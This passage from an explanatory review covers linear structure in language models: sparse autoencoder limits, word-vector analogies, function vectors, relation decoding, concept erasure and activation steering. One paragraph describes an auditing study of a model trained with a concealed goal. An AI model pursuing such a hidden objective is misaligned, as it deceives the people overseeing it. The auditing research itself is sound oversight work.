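This happens because merging two directions into one unit lowers the SAE's penalty. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is a + b. If the SAE uses both directions at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. If it instead uses one unit along (a + b)/√2, the strength is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ, with an equally good reconstruction. Training therefore pushes the SAE towards the second solution, and the "starts with S" unit stays inactive on "short". The toy networks similarly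 merged features that always occurred together, but here the SAE does the merging, even if the language model keeps the two directions separate. Someone using the "starts with S" unit as a detector would miss some words, with nothing in the unit's description to indicate this.

### Do dictionaries beat simpler methods?

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful if it made other tasks easier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE units with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. SAE units cannot add information to the activation, but they might still help when labelled examples are scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, or when the test data differ from the training data. The paper tested all four conditions. Classifiers trained on SAE units did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did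 not consistently improve on the standard methods alone.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of requests it had not been trained on, where classifiers built from a few SAE units were clearly worse. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. SAEs also did worse than simpler methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark described in a later section.

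*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are the wrong tests. Someone who already has labelled examples of harmful requests doesn't need a dictionary, and a probe will do well. Yun and colleagues had turned to sparse coding because probes can only confirm structure that researchers already expect. Smith and colleagues also accept that SAEs can be useful for exploring data.

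The argument is reasonable, and there is some evidence for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but they used SAEs along with other methods, such as searching the training data, so the exercise does not show how much the SAEs contributed. The argument is also more modest than the original hope, because a tool can be useful for generating ideas even if its directions are not the ones the model uses. Its successes are therefore weak evidence for the sum claim.

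### Looking for king and queen in the dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) returned to word analogies, asking whether SAE directions form parallelograms like the one for man, woman, king and queen. They computed the differences between pairs of SAE directions in the language model Gemma 2 2B and grouped similar differences, but found mostly noise.

They then looked at the model's activations for single words, where related pairs were also far from forming parallelograms, partly because the activations varied with irrelevant properties such as word length. When they removed these with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups, the parallelograms became much clearer. Some improvement was guaranteed, because the method picks directions along which pairs from the same relation look alike. The result is compatible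 with the earlier tests of word vectors, in which offsets had a shared part and a larger part specific to each pair.

The failure to find parallelograms among the dictionary's entries is weak evidence against the claim that activations are sums of concepts. If "king" is royal + male and "queen" is royal + female, their activations form a parallelogram with those for "man" and "woman". But a dictionary that had fully broken down these activations would contain "royal", "male" and "female", with no entry for "king" or "queen". Parallelograms among the entries would mean that the SAE had not fully separated the concepts.

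## Do language models use the same arithmetic, and for the same reason?

The search for parallelograms among dictionary entries tested how a language model stores words, not how it answers questions. If language models used the same arithmetic as the word embeddings of 2013, a model asked for the capital of Poland would add a fixed vector to its activation for "Poland" to get "Warsaw", and adding the same vector to its activation for "China" would give "Beijing". Researchers have looked for such vectors since 2023, and others have tried to explain why a network trained to predict words would have them.

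### Turning "China" into "Beijing"

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied GPT2-Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier words and a feedforward block processes the result. Both add their output to a running total, and the model's final step turns the total into a probability for each possible next word. The researchers applied this final step after every layer to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

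When the prompt asked for the capital of Poland, the top word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The feedforward block in layer 19 made this change, so the researchers saved its output as a vector. They then gave the model a meaningless text that repeated "table mug free China", which led it to predict "China". As the model processed this text, they replaced the outputs of the feedforward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector.

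The capital vector moved the correct capital from about 10th place to about 3rd among the model's predictions, on average across the countries tested, and made it the top prediction 21.3% of the time. A vector for capitalising words made the correct answer the top prediction 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. A more natural test used a bare question about a country's capital. Without the vector, the model usually began a full sentence instead of naming the city. The capital vector raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

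Unlike the word2vec test, this test let the model repeat the word in the question. It often did, and for about 37% of countries the vector had no real effect. Sometimes the model named an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. This error suggests that the vector may make cities in general more likely, while the model's activation for the country determines which city it names, much as closeness helped word vectors to find Paris from France. Merullo and colleagues compared the vector only with the unmodified model, so their results do not show whether the vector works this way or truly represents "capital of".

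The mechanism was also far from universal. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the procedure worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capitals and the past tense. For relations that are not one-to-one, such as country to language, the word being asked about never became the top prediction in GPT2-Medium's middle layers. The model still answered 71% of the language questions correctly, so it must have produced those answers in another way.

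### The old test inside one layer

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, repeated the analogy test on the activations of Llama-2-7B. They placed each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and recorded its activation. They computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the nearest activation was the one for Beijing. This gave the right answer 47% of the time.

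Feucht and colleagues suspected that information about spelling and other irrelevant properties was interfering with the arithmetic. Earlier work had identified attention heads that copy the meaning of a previous word and others that copy its exact form. Each head multiplies an activation by a matrix to produce what it adds to the running total. Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of 80 meaning-copying heads and multiplied every activation by the result before doing the arithmetic. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capitals, this was as good as the model's own answers after five worked examples. The heads that copy exact forms worked better for changes such as "code" to "coding".

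Li, Michaud and colleagues had also made parallelograms clearer by removing irrelevant information, but they fitted their transformation to the word pairs. Feucht and colleagues used weights the model already had, so their improvement is better evidence about the model. Summing the matrices of all attention heads gave lower accuracy on most tasks, which shows that the choice of heads matters.

The scores are not comparable with those from 2013, because the candidate answers came only from each task's word list instead of the whole vocabulary. The scores also don't show how much of the success comes from a shared offset. Any vector from countries to capitals may move the activation for China into the right region, where Beijing is the closest capital. Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs would test this, but the experiment did not include them.

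### Vectors that select a task

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a single activation is enough to make the model do the task. They gave the model several examples followed by an irrelevant query, and saved the middle-layer activation at the last arrow. They then gave the model a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one.

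Across 18 tasks and seven models, inserting the saved activation preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither, they reached only 10–20%. The inserted vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the past tense but the vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a vector that they could add instead of substitute. They gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which made the task hard to infer. They then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output on correct examples, and measured how far this restored the right answer. In GPT-J, they summed the average outputs of the ten most effective heads to make a "function vector" for each task.

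With no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector about a third of the way through the network raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer correctly when given ten examples. Adding the layer's average activation for the task, a simpler method, reached only 9.5% in GPT-J, so the choice of heads made a large difference.

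Adding a function vector for capitals makes the model answer with a capital, which looks like word arithmetic. But a function vector also worked for opposites, one of the six tasks, and no constant offset can turn every word into its opposite. If adding v did so, then cold = hot + v and hot = cold + v. Together these equations give 2v = 0, so v would be zero and change nothing. When GPT-J completed sentences that began by asking what a word means, adding the function vector for opposites raised the share with the correct opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

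The vector must therefore select a computation that later layers carry out, rather than supply the difference between the question and the answer. Its small effect in late layers supports this, since few layers remained to do the computation. Todd and colleagues draw the same distinction between function vectors and word-vector offsets. Their results are good evidence for the steering claim but not for the offset claim.

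### Relations that need a matrix

Multiplying an activation by a matrix can pick out part of it, which adding an offset, the same vector for every word, can't do. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes a country's language and the second its capital. Multiplying by a matrix can keep the second entry and discard the first, but adding a vector leaves both in place. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant vector could describe how a model gets from a subject to an answer.

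For the sentence "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation for "Miles Davis" in a middle layer and o the last activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated the computation between them by

o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W describes how small changes in each entry of s affect each entry of o. The researchers calculated W and b from the model for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results. Changes in o predicted with the averaged matrix were too small, so they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J. If βW is the identity matrix, which leaves s as it is, the formula becomes s + b, the same as adding a word-vector offset.

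They tested the formula on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and measured faithfulness, the share of cases in which its top prediction matched the full model's. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The plain offset did worse than the full formula for every type of relation. This is not quite a retest of word vectors, because s and o come from different layers, and an offset could fail simply because those layers use different coordinates.

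*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The table shows how much both sets of results vary by relation.

| Relation | Pairs in the dataset | Faithfulness in GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 84–87% | 88% |
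| Athlete to sport | 318 | 78–81% | 95% |
| Person to occupation | 821 | 41–46% | 71% |
| Company to chief executive | 298 | at most 6% | 5% |

The ranges for GPT-J come from different wordings of the prompt. The figures for OLMo-3-7B make the results look somewhat better than they are, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β using the same subjects that they scored. The results for capitals, the best-known example, also come from very few countries.

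Ignorance alone does not explain the failure on chief executives, since GPT-J correctly named them for 69 companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that one layer may be unable to encode so many possible names linearly, and that the model uses several layers to find the right one.

They also tested whether the model uses the information that W extracts. They inverted the formula to calculate what change in s would turn the answer from "trumpet" to "guitar", and made that change in the running model. For capitals, such edits produced the intended answer 92–94% of the time. The linear map therefore captures information that the model uses to produce its answer.

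Both studies scored only the first token of each answer, which can make a relation look more linear than it is. In the relation from person to university, OLMo-3-7B's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Two relations with years as answers at first scored 100% because both the model and the formula predicted a space before the digits. Rohweder and colleagues corrected the scores to 74% and 79%.

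They also tested which part of the formula carries the relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and fitted one formula for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital formula gave 12 correct answers. When they kept its constant b but took βWs from the formula for largest cities, it still gave 12. The constant alone gave no correct answers. The matrix seems to bring out information about the country, while the constant steers the answer towards the capital.

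This is closer to the arithmetic of 2013 than the use of a matrix suggests. It also resembles what Feucht and colleagues found, because in both cases a relation behaves more like an added vector once the activations are suitably transformed. But the evidence is limited, and the matrices are only partly interchangeable, even for the same countries. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8, and a matrix from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 correct capitals.

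### How word counts produce an offset

The way word vectors are trained gives a fairly direct explanation of why their offsets should match. In its usual form, skip-gram learns to distinguish real pairs of a word w and a nearby word c from fake pairs with a random c. It gives w a vector v_w and c a second kind of vector, u_c, and uses their dot product to estimate the log-odds that the pair is real.

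If training includes k fake pairs for every real one, real examples of the pair occur in proportion to P(w, c) and fake ones in proportion to k P(w)P(c). The best possible estimate is therefore

v_w · u_c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)P(c))] − log k.

Levy and Goldberg derived this result. The first term is the quantity they had used to build their count vectors, which helps explain why those vectors could solve the same analogies.

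Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" removes k and P(c):

(v_queen − v_king) · u_c = log [P(c | queen) / P(c | king)].

If "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also eight times as common near "woman" as near "man", then the offsets from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" both have a dot product of log 8 with the vector for "she". If the two ratios also match for every other nearby word, the offsets have the same dot product with each vector u_c, so they are equal if those vectors span the whole space. The ratio can differ from one nearby word to another, for example 8 for "she" and 1 for "yesterday", as long as it is the same for both pairs.

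In real text, the ratios match only roughly. For instance, "queen" often appears near "bee", but "woman" does not. The match should be worse for capitals, because "Seine" is more common near "Paris" than near "France", but not more common near "Tokyo" than near "Japan". This fits the finding that offsets were much more consistent for verb endings than for facts about the world. Vectors with a few hundred entries also cannot reproduce all the log-ratios exactly, so even if the ratios matched exactly, the offsets might not.

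Several other theories of word vectors depend on similar conditions. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) mention Arora and colleagues' model of a drifting topic vector and Ethayarajh and colleagues' decomposition of the matrix of log-ratios, then derive a related condition for language models.

### From word vectors to a model's last layer

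A language model also uses dot products to express probabilities. Let λ(x) be its last activation after reading the text x, and γ(y) the output vector for the word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Park and colleagues start from this formula. They define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male to female. If the differences between the output vectors in each pair all point in one direction, γ_F, then the dot product λ(x) · γ_F gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a scaling factor for each pair. γ_F is therefore a linear probe on the last activation, λ(x).

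To steer the model toward "queen" over "king" without making it more likely to answer in French, we need to add a vector whose dot product is positive with γ_F and zero with the English-to-French direction. The vector γ_F itself may not work, because its dot product with the English-to-French direction may not be zero.

Park and colleagues solve this with a "causal inner product", a rule for measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors, Σ⁻¹. If the female and French concepts are perpendicular under this rule, the vector Σ⁻¹γ_F changes the odds of a female word without changing the odds of a French one. The rule thus converts between probe and steering vectors, which Yao and colleagues said requires choosing an inner product.

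In Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues found consistent directions for concepts such as gender, translation and country to capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. They also found that directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Lee and colleagues report Golechha and Nandi's objection that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

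Golechha and colleagues later showed that rescaling a space by its covariance can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular, so the right angles between concepts are very weak evidence for the causal inner product. The objection does not apply to the consistent direction of word-pair differences within a concept, because random differences would also be nearly perpendicular. But these differences could still be parallel because the two classes of words differ overall, as the shuffled word pairs showed.

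### Why training might line the differences up

Park and colleagues assume that the differences for a concept share a direction and work out the consequences. Jiang and colleagues try to explain why training would produce that direction. In their theory, texts and words reflect hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". After the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word must be royal but can be male or female.

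Their first theorem concerns texts that leave a concept open. Suppose the odds between the two words in a pair are the same after every such text, and the same for all pairs that differ only in that concept. Then the differences between the output vectors are parallel, apart from any components that don't affect the odds after these texts. This condition is much like the one on word counts. It holds if the concepts are independent, but real concepts often are not. For example, most rulers in history were men, so a text about rulers changes the odds of a male word.

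The second argument works even when the odds do not match. If a text makes it certain that the next word is female, "king" should have zero probability. The formula can only approach zero as λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) grows, so training keeps increasing this dot product. Training on the same texts changes γ(woman) − γ(man) in the same way. In the simplest case, a text that makes a female word certain has the vector f, and one that makes a male word certain has −f. Every training step then adds a multiple of f to each difference, and eventually the differences are so long that their original directions hardly matter.

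Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of training with a single concept. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences between output vectors had average cosines of 0.97 or more, even with randomly chosen dependencies between concepts. The simulated model was only a table with one vector for each text and each word, so this kind of linearity does not require a transformer.

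They also compared translated sentences in Llama-2-7B. The average difference between the activations for French and Spanish sentences aligned better with the French-to-Spanish direction among the output vectors than with unrelated directions. The cosines were much lower than in the simulations, which is understandable because the artificial concepts were much simpler. In the simulations, even concepts that depended on each other got nearly perpendicular directions, which is another reason not to treat right angles as evidence that concepts are independent.

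The explanation for a model's output vectors is very similar to the one for word vectors, because both kinds of training fit dot products to the logarithms of probability ratios. The theory by Jiang and colleagues adds that the training process itself can create parallel differences where the ratios alone would not.

### The gap between the proofs and the experiments

The proofs by Jiang and colleagues and by Park and colleagues apply only to the last activation, but most of the experiments found the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, while probes for dates and places stop improving about halfway through. Function vectors also work best in the early and middle layers.

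Hernandez and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Their formula for an athlete's sport worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then suddenly became much less faithful. They suggest that late layers discard information about the current word to make room for information about the next one. To test this, they removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name. The formula then kept getting more faithful in the late layers, as their explanation predicts.

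A vector added in a middle layer stays in the running total unless later layers cancel it, so the last-layer formula may explain some of its effect. But later layers also respond to the vector, and the function vector for opposites could not work if they didn't. The proofs don't cover these responses. Elhage and colleagues' arguments for linearity do apply to middle layers, but they are not proofs.

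### Does frequency connect the old and new cases?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, investigated why Hernandez and colleagues' formula works for some relations and not others. They counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of the public training text of two OLMo models. For GPT-J, they counted how often both appeared in the same document. They measured linearity with the editing test, in which a calculated change to the subject's activation should make the model give another subject's answer.

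Across 24 factual relations, editing success correlated strongly with the average co-occurrence of subjects and objects (r = 0.82), and less with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average success exceeded 90% for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred at least about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo model. Frequent relations passed this success rate even early in training, so the result is not only due to models becoming more linear as they improve.

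Linearity is harder to separate from knowledge of the facts, because accuracy and editing success rose together for most relations. The most useful exception is the relation from stars to their constellations, for which the larger OLMo model got 84% right after five examples but editing worked only 44% of the time. The names appeared together just 21 times on average, which fits the idea that a model can learn rare facts without representing them linearly. However, ambiguous names could also be part of the reason editing often failed for this relation. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B can misread star names. For example, it most readily associated "rho01 Cnc" with words about computer-controlled machining.

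The correlation with co-occurrence was weaker in the study by Rohweder and colleagues, at 0.46 across 28 relations. A score that ignored the relation had a stronger correlation with faithfulness, at 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. To compute it, they estimated which words the model was likely to produce after phrases such as "France is known for", then checked how highly the model's own answer for each relation ranked among them. In six other models, the score's correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. They conclude that a relation is linear mainly when the subject alone makes the model likely to produce the answer. "France" does this for "Paris", but most people's names do not do it for the names of their fathers.

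The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Their figures of 0.82 and 0.46 are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, measures of linearity and kinds of correlation. Frequent co-occurrence could also be why a model associates "France" with "Paris".

If frequency causes linearity in language models, the cause is somewhat different from the one in word vectors. Merullo and colleagues note that Ethayarajh and colleagues also found a role for frequency in word vectors. But the derivation for word vectors requires the pairs in a relation to have matching ratios across all their neighbouring words, whether or not "France" and "Paris" often appear together. More text does make those ratios more reliable. The link between frequency and linearity in language models is plausible, but the evidence so far is correlational. Merullo and colleagues suggest changing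 the training data so that chosen facts reach a given frequency, which would also test whether frequency is the cause.

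## Does adding or removing a direction change what a model does as intended?

Many researchers mainly want to use linear structure to control models. They began by removing a direction from word vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) searched word2vec vectors trained on Google News for pairs of words whose offset was nearly parallel to the one between "she" and "he". The best 150 pairs included queen and king, but also nurse and surgeon. Ten online workers judged each pair, and for 19% of the pairs, at least five workers said the pair was a gender stereotype.

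### Projecting out gender

Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as she and he or daughter and son. The ten offsets were not parallel, so they took the first principal component, which accounted for most of the variation. Ten random vectors showed no such dominant component. If g is this direction, with length one, the edit to a word vector w is

w′ = w − (w · g)g,

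rescaled to length one. With g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6, the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). They edited every word except those that are gendered by definition, such as "queen". They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that each neutral word was equally close to both.

After the edit, the workers judged only 6% of the best pairs to be stereotypes. "He is to doctor as she is to ?" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse", and accuracy on the 2013 grammar analogies stayed at 57.0%. The edit therefore did what its designers intended by their own measure, how far neutral words extend along g. But the formula sets that measure to zero, so the measure could not detect gender information left elsewhere in the vectors.

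Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the edited vectors still grouped words by gender. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" before the edit and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", and used an algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters without labels. The clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words recovered the leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

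This is less surprising given how little the edit removed. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. A component of that size makes up less than 1% of a vector's squared length, so removing it hardly changes which words are neighbours. "Nurse" and "receptionist" also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to gender, so a classifier that groups them may be detecting a type of job. The distinction matters little for fairness, since a program that sorts job applications could still disadvantage women through such associations. But it limits what the experiment shows about the geometry, because the experiment cannot separate gender stored along other directions from topics that correlate with gender.

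### From repeated projection to exact erasure

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used data to learn which directions to remove. They trained a linear classifier to tell male-leaning from female-leaning words, projected its weight vector out of all the word vectors, and repeated this 35 times, training a new classifier on the remaining vectors each time. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Removing ten learned directions lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked offsets such as she − he lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that dozens or even hundreds of directions carry gender.

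That conclusion does not follow, because projecting out a classifier's weights is an inefficient way to remove a concept. In the earlier example of French and English texts, the offset between the class means was (1, 0) and the classifier's weights pointed along (1, −0.8). Projecting out the weights leaves a difference of about (0.39, 0.49) between the means, which a second classifier can use to sort about 59% of texts correctly. Projecting out the offset makes the means equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) tested this on gender in word vectors. One projection along the difference of means prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 repeated projections did, and it changed the words' neighbours less.

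Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that equal means are exactly what is needed. If every class has the same mean, no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores its input, and if the means differ, some linear classifier can. They also derived the edit that equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For two classes with offset δ, covariance matrix Σ and overall mean μ, their formula becomes

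x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction measures how strongly the concept is present with the classifier's weights, Σ⁻¹δ, and the edit then moves the activation along the offset. Bolukbasi and colleagues' formula uses g for both steps. In the two-class example, LEACE subtracts x₁ − 0.8x₂ from the first entry, with both entries measured from their means. If the classes are the same size, the average squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for projecting out the offset.

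The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it holds exactly only on the data used to compute the means. It also applies to the dataset as a whole, so a concept may still be detectable within parts of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the activations with gender erased, the gap rose to 0.158.

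He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some of this is unavoidable. If profession and gender are associated, no edit can give men and women the same average both overall and within each profession without removing all linear information about profession. Suppose that 80% of nurses and 20% of surgeons are women, that the two jobs are equally common, and that one number encodes the job as 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Women then average 0.6 and men −0.6. Subtracting 1.2 from every woman's number equalises these averages, but it puts female nurses at −0.2 while male nurses stay at 1, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the number.

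He and colleagues found the same effect in real data. After they used LEACE to remove information about chest tubes from the activations for chest X-rays, classifiers could still detect a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Within each diagnosis, their alternative equalises the mean activations of patients with and without a tube, so it keeps any information about the tube that the diagnosis itself provides.

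### Does the model miss what was removed?

Erasing a concept can also test whether a model uses it. A probe cannot determine this, and control tasks had shown that a probe can succeed even by memorising arbitrary labels. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final activations by repeated projection and measured how well BERT still predicted words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because the words were visible in its input.

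| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's word predictions, so BERT's last step does not seem to need it. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. Removing parts of speech lowered prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did. Removing grammatical roles took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, but removing that many at random did almost as much damage, so most of the damage cannot be attributed to losing grammatical roles in particular.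 Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, though six is too few to establish a general rule.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment for parts of speech, this time erasing them from one layer at a time. Repeated projection removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. The removal method therefore changed where BERT appeared to rely on parts of speech. The LEACE result is more credible because LEACE removes much less besides the concept.

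They then erased parts of speech from every layer of several larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model depends on something in those directions. It is less certain that it depends on grammar, because equalising the average representations of nouns and verbs also removes any other average difference between them. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24 bits, above the 2.90 of a model that uses only word frequencies, so it would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

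### From sentence arithmetic to "Love" minus "Hate"

Controlling text by adding vectors began with autoencoders, which convert a sentence to a vector and back. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) changed the tense and sentiment of sentences by adding vectors to their encodings. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) used differences between average encodings for the same purpose and cited the king and queen arithmetic as its inspiration.

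In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that could steer an ordinary language model. For each sentence, they searched for a vector that made GPT-2 produce that sentence when added to the model's activations. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed "bland" to "tasty". Subtracting 1.5 times the difference from the vector for a sentence about excellent taste produced repetitive text about bitter taste, while subtracting twice the difference produced "the taste is unpleasant". The paper's related-work section discusses text autoencoders and other ways to control a language model, but not word analogies or image generators.

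The results were comparable to those of some autoencoders built for the task. But an optimiser produced the sentence vectors, so they may be nothing like the activations GPT-2 normally computes.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used a language model's own activations to build steering vectors in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They cited word analogies and image generators as earlier cases of vector arithmetic, and called the smile vector the most famous. Drawing on Elhage and colleagues' theory of superposition, they hypothesized that one direction should work across many inputs. The earlier work gave them precedents and a procedure, but they had to provide the evidence for language models themselves.

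To make a model more positive, researchers ran it on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and recorded the activations in one middle layer. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. They then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to that layer's activations at the start of the user's prompt, and the model continued as usual. For example, if "Love" gives (2, 1) and "Hate" gives (−1, 1), the vector is (3, 0), and adding it at strength 2 turns an activation of (−2, 4) into (4, 4). In one sample, the steered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

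In a larger test, models had to continue 1,000 film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and a separate classifier scored the results. Steering raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 42% to 67% on negative reviews and from 14% to 27% on positive ones. The steered text was less fluent and less relevant to the review.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues added random vectors, scaled to the length of an "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector, to GPT-2-XL's activations and compared the effects on the model's output. They did not include this control in their main tests of topic, sentiment and toxicity. The omission hardly matters for some of these results. A vector for weddings raised the share of texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%, which no random disturbance would do. The omission matters more where the effect is less specific. Any disturbance that garbles a continuation could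 raise a sentiment success rate of 14% towards 50%, but it could not so easily produce the 67% achieved with steering. Steering also lowered toxicity in the older model OPT from 0.134 to 0.112 while making its text less fluent, and a random vector would have been a useful comparison here.

### Averaging over many examples

Like a pair of words chosen to differ in gender, a pair of prompts chosen to differ in sentiment also differs in other ways. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello study, and colleagues averaged over many examples. They used linear probes to find attention heads whose outputs differed between true and false answers, then shifted those outputs towards the true answers as the model generated its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, this raised the truthfulness score of the language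 model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful.

Li and colleagues also found that shifting activations along the difference of means worked better than shifting them along the probe's weights, and that shifting them in a random direction had almost no effect. This fits the two-class example, in which only the difference of means moves one class's mean onto the other's.

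Rimsky and colleagues (2024) applied the averaging to a chat model in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in each pair asked the same two-choice question, but one ended with the answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other ended with the answer that did not. They subtracted the activations at the answer letter, which cancels the shared question as with other matched pairs, and averaged the differences. Adding the result to the model's activations after the user's prompt could increase or decrease how often the behaviour appeared, both in two-choice questions and in open-ended answers, including in models that already had instructions about how to behave.

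### When steering fails

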